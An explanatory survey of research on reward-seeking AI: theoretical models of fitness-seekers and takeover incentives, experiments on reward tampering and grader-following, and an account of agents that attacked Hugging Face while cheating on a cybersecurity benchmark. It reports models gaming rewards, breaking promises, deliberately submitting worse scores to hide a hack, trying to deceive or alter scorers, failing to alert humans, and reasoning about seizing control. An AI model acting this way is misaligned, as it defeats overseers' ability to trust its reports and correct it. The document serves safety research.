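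The simulations also show that the rarer reward-seeking is initially, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant. This is because, while the share of reward-seeking p is small, each round of training increases it by an amount roughly proportional to p². If one kind of task is just enough to make reward-seeking dominant from a starting share of 10%, about ten kinds are needed from 1% and about a hundred from 0.1%, assuming that the reasoning carries over fully between tasks. The post's author warns against taking the details seriously. The result assumes that reasoning about reward has an early advantage. Ordinary skills can also carry over between tasks, as arithmetic does between contracts and ledgers, without any thought of reward.

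Mallen says that a system's reflection on what it wants may be the dominant influence on AI systems' motives, and that his model leaves this out. He also expects motives to spread between systems somewhat as human culture does, once the systems have better memory and ways to communicate.

### Kinds of fitness-seeker

A system might seek reward or one of several other things near the end of the causal chain. Writing for Redwood Research in January 2026, Mallen distinguished three idealised cases, though he expects real systems to be less tidy.

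A system that seeks reward on the episode wants the reward for the episode in which it is currently acting. If a bug let it overwrite the reward value used in the training update, it would do so even if the tests still failed and the log showed a low score.

A system that seeks return on the action seeks only the return that follows its current action. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, that reward is the return for every action, so the system behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two behave differently when training rewards each action separately. Suppose an overseer gives an approval score to every command, and the system can raise the score for command 40 by 0.2 in a way that lowers the score for each of the next ten commands by 0.1. A system that seeks reward on the episode would not do this, because it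 would lose 1 to gain 0.2, but a system that seeks only the reward for command 40 would.

Developers could use this selfishness by training a system with separate approval scores and then removing them in deployment, so that every action's return was again the reward for the whole episode. The actions would still work together on normal jobs. A takeover would be harder to organise, because no single action could carry one out. The earlier actions would have to rely on the later ones to share the reward once they controlled it, and each action might leave the risky work to the others. Mallen finds this only slightly reassuring, because the actions that gained control could share the reward while giving up almost nothing.

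An influence-seeker wants to be the pattern that controls behaviour in deployment, and will give up reward to achieve this. It differs most clearly from a reward-seeker in what Mallen calls an honest test. The developers offer the system full control of its own training inside an isolated container, and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers may then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker, like a schemer, should behave well because misbehaviour could prevent its deployment. But a reward-seeker that doubts the offer may also behave well, so good behaviour is only weak evidence that a system is not a reward-seeker.

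Quirks of the training software may favour systems that aim to have their behaviour reinforced over systems that aim for high returns. Many programs limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, often to about 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return brings no further reinforcement, so a system that gambled on enormous returns would do worse than one that aimed directly at reinforcement.

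### The length of an episode

A reward-seeker can gain from a takeover only if it has time to carry one out before its reward is settled. Suppose the office assistant gets one reward at the end of the episode and expects 0.6 from an honest job. A successful takeover would let it enter a 1, and a failed one would leave it with 0. If a takeover needs 5,000 commands and the job allows 300, the assistant will not attempt one, however good it is at fighting. If the episode covers a year of work, the assistant has time for a takeover, and attempting one gives a higher expected reward than honest work when the chance of success is above 60%. The threshold is the same as for the assistant that worked indefinitely without a risk of replacement, but here it matters only if the episode is long enough for a takeover.

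A long episode makes takeover possible, but the assistant may find it easier to work honestly until the last moment and then forge the final score. If forging the score would succeed 90% of the time, a takeover would need a higher chance of success to be worth attempting.

An episode is a stretch of actions that share a reward, so it can be shorter or longer than a single conversation or job. If developers train an assistant to review its own work and reward the review separately, the review is its own episode, and the assistant gains no reward during it by protecting the earlier work. Developers might also train a system during deployment and score all its work by the project's overall success, in which case the system could treat the entire deployment as one episode.

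Developers have some control over how much an agent could gain from subversion. Redwood Research suggests breaking large assignments into small ones and giving them to separate copies of the agent. A copy with a small budget for improving one part of the training process has less to gain from subversion than one told to advance the frontier of AI. The copies would probably also cooperate less well on the larger goal.

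It is less clear what a reward-seeker would do if it believed that nobody would score its work. It might act on the small chance that it was still in training, since systems that do so avoid mistakenly slacking off during training. Or its other motives might guide its behavior instead, with good or bad results. For example, if it also cared a little about doing good work, it might do that work more sincerely than it had under supervision.

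### Modest wants and selfish copies

Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are safer than schemers in several ways. A schemer typically wants something that people cannot give it without giving up control of the world. Many fitness-seekers want a high number or a place in the next release, and people could easily provide either. Most also have no reason to sabotage the safety of future systems, because they don't care what happens years from now.

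Reward-seekers find it harder than schemers to cooperate against people, because each copy wants reward for itself, whereas copies of a schemer may want the same future. If developers use one copy of a reward-seeker to monitor another, the monitor can earn reward by reporting an attack and gains nothing by hiding it. This helps only while the developers can recognise an attack when it is reported, since reporting one too subtle for them to recognise may earn the monitor no reward. The attacker might also persuade the monitor that it will get more reward after a takeover.

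Reward-seekers are also likely to reveal themselves at first, since they have no reason to wait for a later episode. Developers can improve their chances of noticing by keeping some careful checks out of training. A gap between the training scores and the results of those checks would be evidence of reward hacking, though a schemer could produce the same gap.

Even if these systems were harmless, they might still do the most important work badly, because a fitness-seeker tries to do well only where somebody might check. Redwood Research worries especially about AI safety research, which is harder to check than work that makes AI systems more capable. Reward-seeking assistants could therefore speed up AI development while producing safety research that only looked sound.

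### How punishment could select for patience

Catching a reward-seeker helps only if the developers respond well. The easiest response is to punish whatever they caught, but Mallen credits Ajeya Cotra with the argument that this may produce a more patient system. Cotra made this argument in 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which imagines a company called Magma training a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks with human feedback. Magma is racing to build more capable systems and takes only the simplest safety measures.

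Cotra expects Alex to learn to make its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who score it, which she calls playing the training game. Honesty would sometimes lower its reward, because the evaluators have biases and make mistakes. If Magma catches Alex breaking its rules, penalises it and trains it on similar cases, the visible offences will probably become much rarer. But Alex would maximise its reward by learning to avoid whatever people could punish later, and they could not punish a swift coup that left nobody able to change its reward.

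A small calculation shows how punishment moves the line. Suppose the office assistant averages 0.7 for honest work and receives 1 for a forgery that nobody notices. If the operator catches the forgery, its reward is −L. With a chance d of being caught, the forgery pays when

d < 0.3/(1 + L)

With no penalty beyond a score of 0, the assistant forges whenever the risk of being caught is below 30%. If the penalty L is 2, it forges when the risk is below 10%, and if L is 29, below 1%. Each increase in L prevents some forgeries but leaves the ones the operator is least likely to see. She would therefore record far fewer forgeries even if the assistant's motive had not changed.

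This reasoning assumes that punishment changes the assistant's estimate of the risks but not its goal. Training might also change the goal, and could make the assistant averse to forgery even when it was sure it wouldn't be caught. Cotra considers the possibility that training favours honest systems, but thinks relying on this is dangerous because honesty would have to survive even though it sometimes earned less reward. She presents her conclusion as conditional on Magma moving hastily and taking only simple precautions, and even then she is not certain of it.

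Mallen adds that each time developers remove a reward-seeker they have noticed, they favour systems that would have stayed hidden. These include influence-seekers, schemers and reward-seekers that have learned to distrust honest tests. Developers could avoid this by refusing to train against their own tests, but if training keeps producing misaligned systems, those systems will keep failing the tests. Developers would then have to deploy a system they knew to be misaligned, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind their competitors. Mallen also sees a better possible outcome, in which visible misbehaviour persuades a company to slow down and pay for more careful training.

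### Taking the reward by force

Cotra argues that Alex would eventually attempt a takeover because controlling its own reward would let it get the highest reward every time. People who are still training Alex cannot give it that, because the training works only if better results earn more. In her account, as many copies of Alex automate research and people lose track of what they are doing, a takeover becomes more likely to succeed, until attempting one is worth more to Alex than continued obedience. The argument does not depend on Alex losing patience.

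Cotra thinks Alex would probably try to take control if it wanted reward, whichever of several things "reward" meant to it. If it wants a number in a data centre, it could seize the building and defend it. If it wants particular people to enter that number, it could take them hostage. If it wants them to believe that it is doing well, it could control everything they see. Each of these is possible only if Alex is far more powerful than the office assistant in most of the examples. Cotra thinks Alex would probably also try to take control if it had developed motives other than reward, since most of them would be easier to pursue without people retraining it.

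Her point about imperfect reward is strongest during training. After training, developers could give a system nearly everything it wanted without undermining its training, as Mallen recommends in his proposal to satisfy easily satisfied preferences. Redwood Research accepts that this might not be enough for a very capable system. People are unpredictable, and a system that could easily overpower them might get its reward more reliably by doing so. It might not need a war to do this if earlier systems had already left the developers with little idea of what was happening inside their company.

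Mallen shares some of the doubt that wanting reward on one episode would directly lead a system to take over the world. He also doubts that systems powerful enough to take over will still be fitness-seekers. Long-term goals have an advantage over short-term ones because a system with a long-term goal has a reason to pass it on to other copies through shared notes and memory. One copy that acquired such a goal during an ambitious project might be enough to start it spreading. In that case, the system that attempted a takeover would want something other than the reward it had originally learned to seek.

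## What experiments and incidents show about trained models

A trained model would behave like the pure reinforcement learning agent in the argument only if it found a way to hack its reward, wanted the reward enough to use the hack, waited if waiting improved its chances, and sought control over people who could take the reward back. There is plenty of evidence that models find hacks, and some evidence that training can make them act on what they think earns reward. The most informative case on waiting and control is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to cheat on a test.

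### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that had learned minor forms of gaming would move on to worse ones by itself. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattering a user's political views and working up to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a kind of task it had never trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward, and it occasionally did.

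Denison's result suggests that an office assistant that never tampered with the score log in training can sometimes do so later, because habits learned from smaller offences carry over. The behaviour was rare, and the researchers had designed the tasks to lead up to it.

### A model that marks its own work

Africa and Ting let the model enter its own score, so that it would have no difficulty finding the hack. They first prove a result about agents that can always take an action that brings the maximum reward of 1. If honest work brings at most r_task on average, an agent that chooses it even once loses at least 1 − r_task in expected reward, whatever its discount factor. An assistant that can earn no more than 0.7 honestly would lose at least 0.3. The proof assumes that the hack stays available whatever the agent does, so it doesn't account for an operator who might notice.

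They then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising a news story in one sentence. Training used a policy-gradient method with a baseline and ran for 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was the true score for the answer. In the second condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

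When Llama's own grade was the reward for its summaries, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the true score, based on word overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. In the control condition both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average true score. On summaries it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the software ignored the grade. The models were therefore overconfident even when a higher grade did not raise the reward. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation reached only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward.

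The difference of 0.37 on summaries probably reflects worse summaries as well as higher self-grades. If the models that got no benefit from their grades wrote summaries worth about 0.20, as in the control condition, they were grading themselves at about 0.75. The models that did benefit graded themselves at about 0.97 and wrote worse summaries. Once every grade is close to 1, no attempt beats the baseline by much, so the update reinforces almost nothing and the summaries stop improving. Grade inflation did not always displace the task, though, since Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

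A model can behave this way without wanting reward. In the experiment, two small models learned through ordinary training on easy tasks to control their reward signal when doing so took only a single number. This doesn't show that either model would look for the number if somebody hid it.

### Cheating that spreads

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, used more realistic tasks. The researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats were possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share its developers' aims.

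That second finding fits a pure reinforcement learning agent poorly, because the trained model seemed to pick up a broader bad character along with the cheating. Telling the model during training that the cheat was acceptable, a method called "inoculation prompting", reduced how much the same cheats changed its behaviour elsewhere. If reward alone had explained the model's behaviour, this change in instructions should have mattered much less.

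### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Scores alone don't show whether a model is seeking reward or wants to do good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its output, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. The researchers work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

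Simply telling the model in its prompt what the grader likes does not work well. The model may disbelieve an odd claim, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a prompt in which the grader and the user preferred different styles of code, the model treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

They used synthetic document finetuning instead, which puts the claim into the model's background knowledge. It works as follows:

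1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which some party has a particular preference. For example, OpenAI's grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, to ordinary loops.
2. A language model breaks the description into separate facts and writes about 4,600 documents that take them for granted, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
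3. The researchers train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as it once learned to predict ordinary text.
4. They give it programming jobs that do not mention the preference, and count how often it uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what each party rewards or prefers. If they also depicted AI systems obeying the grader, the model might simply imitate those systems.

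The first version of the method failed because it changed one party's preference at a time, and models inferred the other parties' preferences from that change. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model devoted to its users might adopt whatever the grader liked because it assumed that users liked it too.

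So the researchers trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. In the office example, one copy of the assistant would learn that the scoring program rewards short contracts and the operator likes long ones, and the other would learn the opposite. If the first copy wrote short contracts 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in favour of the scoring program. If the assistant followed the operator instead, the second copy would write short contracts more often than the first.

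A gap in percentage points can hide a strong effect when a behaviour is already very rare or very common, so the researchers usually report it in log-odds:

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂))

R₁ is how often the model shows the behaviour when the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it does so when only the other party prefers it.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the version trained to please the grader followed it over users by 81 points. The method identified the right party in almost every comparison, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers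 think their training hadn't fully overcome that tendency.

### Across o3's training

They next applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints are not the public version of o3. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features of programming style, six pairings of parties, and both directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law, which served as a control because programmers rarely think about it.

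On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whichever party the researchers set against it. Pairings without the grader changed much less. This counts against the possibility that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better, since that would have made them more responsive to every party. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

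Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A supervisor asks the model to promise never to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model needs that tool to complete its programming task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and the last two columns are calculated from those rates.

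| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Changing the grader's preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The 9% is especially informative because the leadership in those documents wanted the task completed. A model that followed its developers should therefore have broken the promise, as should a model that cared only about finishing the job.

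But the documents did not make the late checkpoint dishonest, because it broke its promise at about the same rate before reading any of them. Even then, it acted as if it assumed that the grader rewarded finished work. In one transcript, which the researchers say they picked for illustration, the model recalls that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader will run tests and mark an unfinished job as failed, then makes the promise and breaks it. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

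### Models that learned to hack

Redwood Research supplied two more models that it had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automated tests. Both had learned to pass the tests by rewriting the test files, a form of wireheading. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version, again using the choice between comprehensions and loops. Each figure in the table is the gap between the two sets of documents, in percentage points, not how often a model cheated.

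| Model | Comparison | Original | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Grader against each of the other three parties, averaged | 33 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Grader against users | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Grader against each of the other three parties, averaged | 2 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Grader against users | 0 | 7 |

The documents never mentioned test files. Learning only to rewrite those files would not have led a model to use the loop style the grader preferred, so the rise from 33 to 86 suggests that the model had also learned a more general habit of doing what the grader prefers. Kimi K2.5 had learned much less of this habit from similar training. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that Kimi K2.5 learned reward-seeking more slowly.

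### How close this comes to wanting reward

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This covers both schemers and models that value reward for itself, and the method cannot distinguish between them. It does rule out a model that has never learned to represent its grader and repeats whatever tended to earn reward, because such a model wouldn't respond to information about what the grader rewards.

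The late o3 checkpoint's 87% does not meet Turner's condition for admitting that he was wrong, although it is above his 70% threshold. He also requires an attempt to influence the reward signal, and the model made none when choosing between finishing the task and keeping a promise. In a closer match, a user asked for an odd number, accompanying data revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint gave an even number, but this is a single selected transcript. Across the tests designed to tempt reward-seekers, the o3 checkpoints chose an action aimed at the grader 39–42% of the time. They reasoned openly about the grader in only 30–32% of transcripts, so reading a model's reasoning would miss some cases.

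Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation had been contributing to that reward.

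The o3 result comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises rather than the long projects in which a takeover might be worthwhile. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. More capable models might also detect that their beliefs have been altered and hide how they would otherwise behave.

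### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and submit a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained administrator-level access to part of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

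OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, also took part. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' messages and reasoning: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Cotra wrote the 2022 account of a model called Alex that seizes control of its reward.

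Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They based this on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer seemed to be the primary motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30.

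The motive matters because stealing an answer leaves the scoring alone, whereas studying the scorer in order to alter it is a step towards wireheading. OpenAI puts more weight on stealing in its technical report. It describes the agents as looking for solutions online and classes this as reward hacking, but it also reports that they tried to inject code into the evaluator's container. The classification isn't enough to fully reconcile the two accounts, because most agents had both interests and a record of an earlier attempt could contain either an answer or information about the scorer.

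The classification is shaky. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They didn't have time to carefully check its labels for the agents' motives. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, because it had taken part in the incident.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that such cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer agents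 could reason about a task, the more likely they were to join in.

All this is compatible with agents that want reward, but also with agents that have a mixture of reinforced habits, such as searching their surroundings when a task seems blocked. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software of its public products. This difference could come from habits that depend on context, or from agents that seek reward and expect the graders of those products to punish break-ins.

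### A hack held back

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw, and could have submitted it for a perfect score. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, so they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They therefore spent days trying to deceive or alter this scorer, although OpenAI was not using one.

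This is an accidental version of the experiment with synthetic documents. A false belief about the grader changed the agents' behavior on an enormous scale. Nobody ran a comparison group of agents with the true belief, but it is hard to see why the agents would put so much effort into faking their transcripts unless they cared about passing.

None of the experiments above, and neither investigation of the incident, shows a model postponing a reward hack to gain control over people. The ExploitGym agents come closest, because they held back a working hack while they tried to gain control over the scorer. But they expected the hack to fail if they used it straight away. Suppose an agent gave the flag a 5% chance of passing that day and a 50% chance after more work on the scorer. It could submit only once, and submitting ended its run, so it lost nothing by continuing to work while its budget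 lasted. The patient agent in the takeover argument, by contrast, gives up reward it could have now to get more later.

One agent prepared a more ambitious hack, which would interfere with the scoring when it submitted its flag. It then estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, and it deleted the preparations minutes before submitting. An agent that sought only the highest chance of a pass would have made the same choice.

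Højmark and colleagues cite another kind of restraint, from Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had accessed the correct answers without permission, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up a little of its score to lower the risk of losing the rest, much as the office assistant might forge a 0.9 instead of a 1. The model was hiding a hack it had already carried out, which is very different from waiting for a chance to take over.

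### Sacrifice, secrecy and control

The ExploitGym agents cooperated readily, which selfish reward-seekers should find hard to do. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments likely to make them fail so that others could learn about the scorer. Often these volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One reasoned that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero". But a pure agent in that position would have been indifferent, with no reason to do as the others asked. The agents seem to have cared somewhat about their peers as well as their own scores, possibly because OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams.

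The agents mostly tried to deceive the automated scorer. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of a way to fake what a command had done. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people, although they warn that their searches could have missed stronger cases. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did. This is discouraging for plans to have copies of a model monitor one another, but it doesn't test the proposal to reward a monitor for each attack it reports, because nobody had offered these agents a reward for reporting.

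The incident gives little support to the last step of the argument, in which an agent disempowers people to keep its reward. An ExploitGym agent needed to pass the scorer's check only once, so a brief hack would have been enough. When Hugging Face cut off the intruders, one agent blamed an overloaded server and decided to wait, according to reasoning the investigators quote. Another reported to the board that a credential no longer worked. Most of the agents had already stopped by then, apparently because an outside process ended their runs, so nobody knows whether they would have passed.

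Cotra found the incident as a whole much more alarming. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), she wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The investigation gives her good grounds for concern about what such agents can do together and how readily they override their own ethical doubts, but it provides less evidence about whether they would want to take over. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and their remit did not include whether its agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

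The incident was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers deliberately acting against their users' intentions, in a study published in May 2026. The cases included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide the evidence. It is unclear from the total how many of those agents were seeking reward, which is why METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

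## Agents that judge the world instead of a signal

Nobody chose the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Designers who could choose an agent's motives might avoid reward altogether and have the agent aim at the results that reward was supposed to measure. Several researchers proposed theoretical designs of this kind, mostly before today's language models existed, and argued that such an agent would have no reason to wirehead.

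### Two ways to score a plan

A planning agent predicts what each plan would lead to and then scores the prediction. The pure reinforcement learning agent predicts the rewards it would receive and adds them up. A world-valuing agent predicts what the world would be like and scores that, using a utility function u that gives a number to each possible state of the world:

V(plan) = Σ P(w | plan) u(w)

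Here w ranges over the possible states, and P(w | plan) is the probability the agent now assigns to w if it follows the plan. An agent that looks many steps ahead sums the discounted values of later states, just as a reinforcement learner sums discounted rewards.

Suppose the office assistant's utility for each job is the actual quality of the work, from 0 to 1, and honest work averages 0.7. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 70. Forging the score log for one job and then going back to work is worth 69.3, and forging it and then stopping work is worth 0. The assistant correctly predicts that forging would fill the log with 1s, but logged scores don't count toward its utility, so it leaves the log alone.

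Tomasik's (2014) essay on wireheading describes the difference as one of timing. Imagine an agent that could rewrite its own code so that it always reports the maximum reward. If it cares what the code will report after the rewrite, rewriting is the quickest way to succeed. If it judges the rewrite beforehand by its current utility function, it foresees a later self that has stopped doing anything useful. Tomasik makes the same point about people with a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine that would convince you that you, your family and the whole world were perfectly happy. Someone who cares about their family would refuse to plug in, even though they would have no complaints once inside.

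### Dewey's and Hibbard's designs

In a 2011 paper, Dewey warned that a reinforcement learning agent serves people only as a means to reward, and proposed an alternative he called an observation-utility maximiser. Its designers give it a function that assigns a number to its whole history of actions and observations. The agent applies this function itself when it compares plans, so there is no incoming reward for it to seize. An assistant built this way could still edit the score log, but it would gain from doing so only if the function gave credit for the log's contents.

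If the function gives credit for merely seeing a signed contract, the assistant can forge what it sees, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did. The designers could write a function that detects, based on the assistant's past actions, when it has installed a filter on its own inputs, and disregards everything the assistant saw afterwards. But they would have to anticipate every such trick.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a more general remedy in which the agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. He gives the example of judging whether his dogs are happy when they are out of sight. Because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs' well-being, and his observations matter only as evidence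 of it.

The designers have to describe what they care about and let the agent find whatever matches, because they can't point to a part of a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. One of Hibbard's examples is a function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which works only if the agent can recognise both John Smith and health. The office assistant would need a description of a sound contract.

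Hibbard tests the idea on two tiny environments. In one, a variable is true or false and takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. It can observe the variable or make its own sensor show any value. If it leaves the sensor alone, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it keeps the sensor faked, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. The result is the same in the other environment, where the agent never observes the target variable directly and has to infer it from two others.

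In both cases, the agent avoids delusion because it needs information. Hibbard points out that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on continuing to observe. It would neither gain nor lose by faking its sensors. An office is far less predictable, so the assistant has to keep reading its real correspondence to find out which clauses customers dispute.

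Hibbard proves that an agent wouldn't choose to rewrite its utility function into one that is easier to satisfy, because it would judge the rewrite by the function it already has. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. The proof applies equally to a pure reinforcement learning agent, which wouldn't choose to stop wanting reward. Hibbard acknowledges that the rest of his case consists of two examples, with no general proof that agents judging the world instead of a signal avoid delusion.

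### Utility functions that favour delusion

Defining utility over the state of the world does not by itself prevent wireheading, because the agent's sensors and the score log are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into the self-delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its own incoming signal, and the inner state, which is everything else. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains nothing from the self-delusion. But a designer could also define utility as the signal that arrives after any tampering. This is formally a function of the state of the world, and an agent that maximised it would wirehead just like a reward maximiser.

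An agent's utility can also depend partly on the signal. Everitt and Hutter show that if self-delusion can change the utility of a state by no more than a small amount ε, it can change the value of a plan by no more than ε. But their model covers a single decision, and small amounts add up over many jobs. Suppose the assistant's utility for each job is the quality of the work plus w times the number in the log. If it spends one job forging the log, it loses about 0.7 and gains 0.3w on every later job, or 29.7w in total at γ = 0.99. If there is no risk of being caught, forging is worthwhile once w is above about 2.4%. The assistant would then return to drafting good contracts, with a modest interest in keeping the forged log unchanged. This is what Byrnes's weak wireheading drive might look like in an agent that mostly cares about its work.

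### The path through the reward function

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to interfere with. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for something the agent tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond. The chain can include dotted arrows, because what the agent knows affects its later decisions.

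For an office assistant that maximises reward, and whose work a program scores, two types of chain lead to the diamond:

action → contract → reward

action → scoring program → reward

The designers want the assistant to use the chain through the contract, and using the chain through the scoring program is tampering. Both chains exist because tomorrow's reward is the score tomorrow's program gives tomorrow's contract, and the assistant can affect either one. A diagram like this can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. For example, if the program already gave every contract full marks, the assistant would have no reason to rewrite it, even though the chain would still exist.

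A current-reward-function agent scores possible futures with the reward function it has now. In symbols, with S_k for the state of the world at step k, Θ_k for the reward function in force at step k and t for the present, the two agents maximise these sums over future steps, leaving out discounting:

Reward maximiser: Σ R(S_k; Θ_k)

Current-reward-function agent: Σ R(S_k; Θ_t)

The only change is that Θ_k becomes Θ_t. Every diamond in the diagram now depends on today's scoring program. That program was in place before the assistant acted, so no arrow runs to it from the action, and the tampering chain is gone. Suppose the assistant considers rewriting the program to award a 1 for blank pages. A reward maximiser predicts a 1 for every job, while a current-reward-function agent runs today's program on the blank pages it would submit and gets 0.

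Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, theoretical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent must be able to find out how the reward function would score a situation without bringing that situation about, which they call query access. This is often feasible when the reward function is a program. An office that relied on the operator's judgement would need a program that imitated that judgement.

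Some planning agents look very similar but lack this protection. They learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received, then choose plans with high predicted reward. If a fault once filled the log with 1s, such an assistant could learn that a corrupted log is associated with high reward and start to prefer plans that corrupt it.

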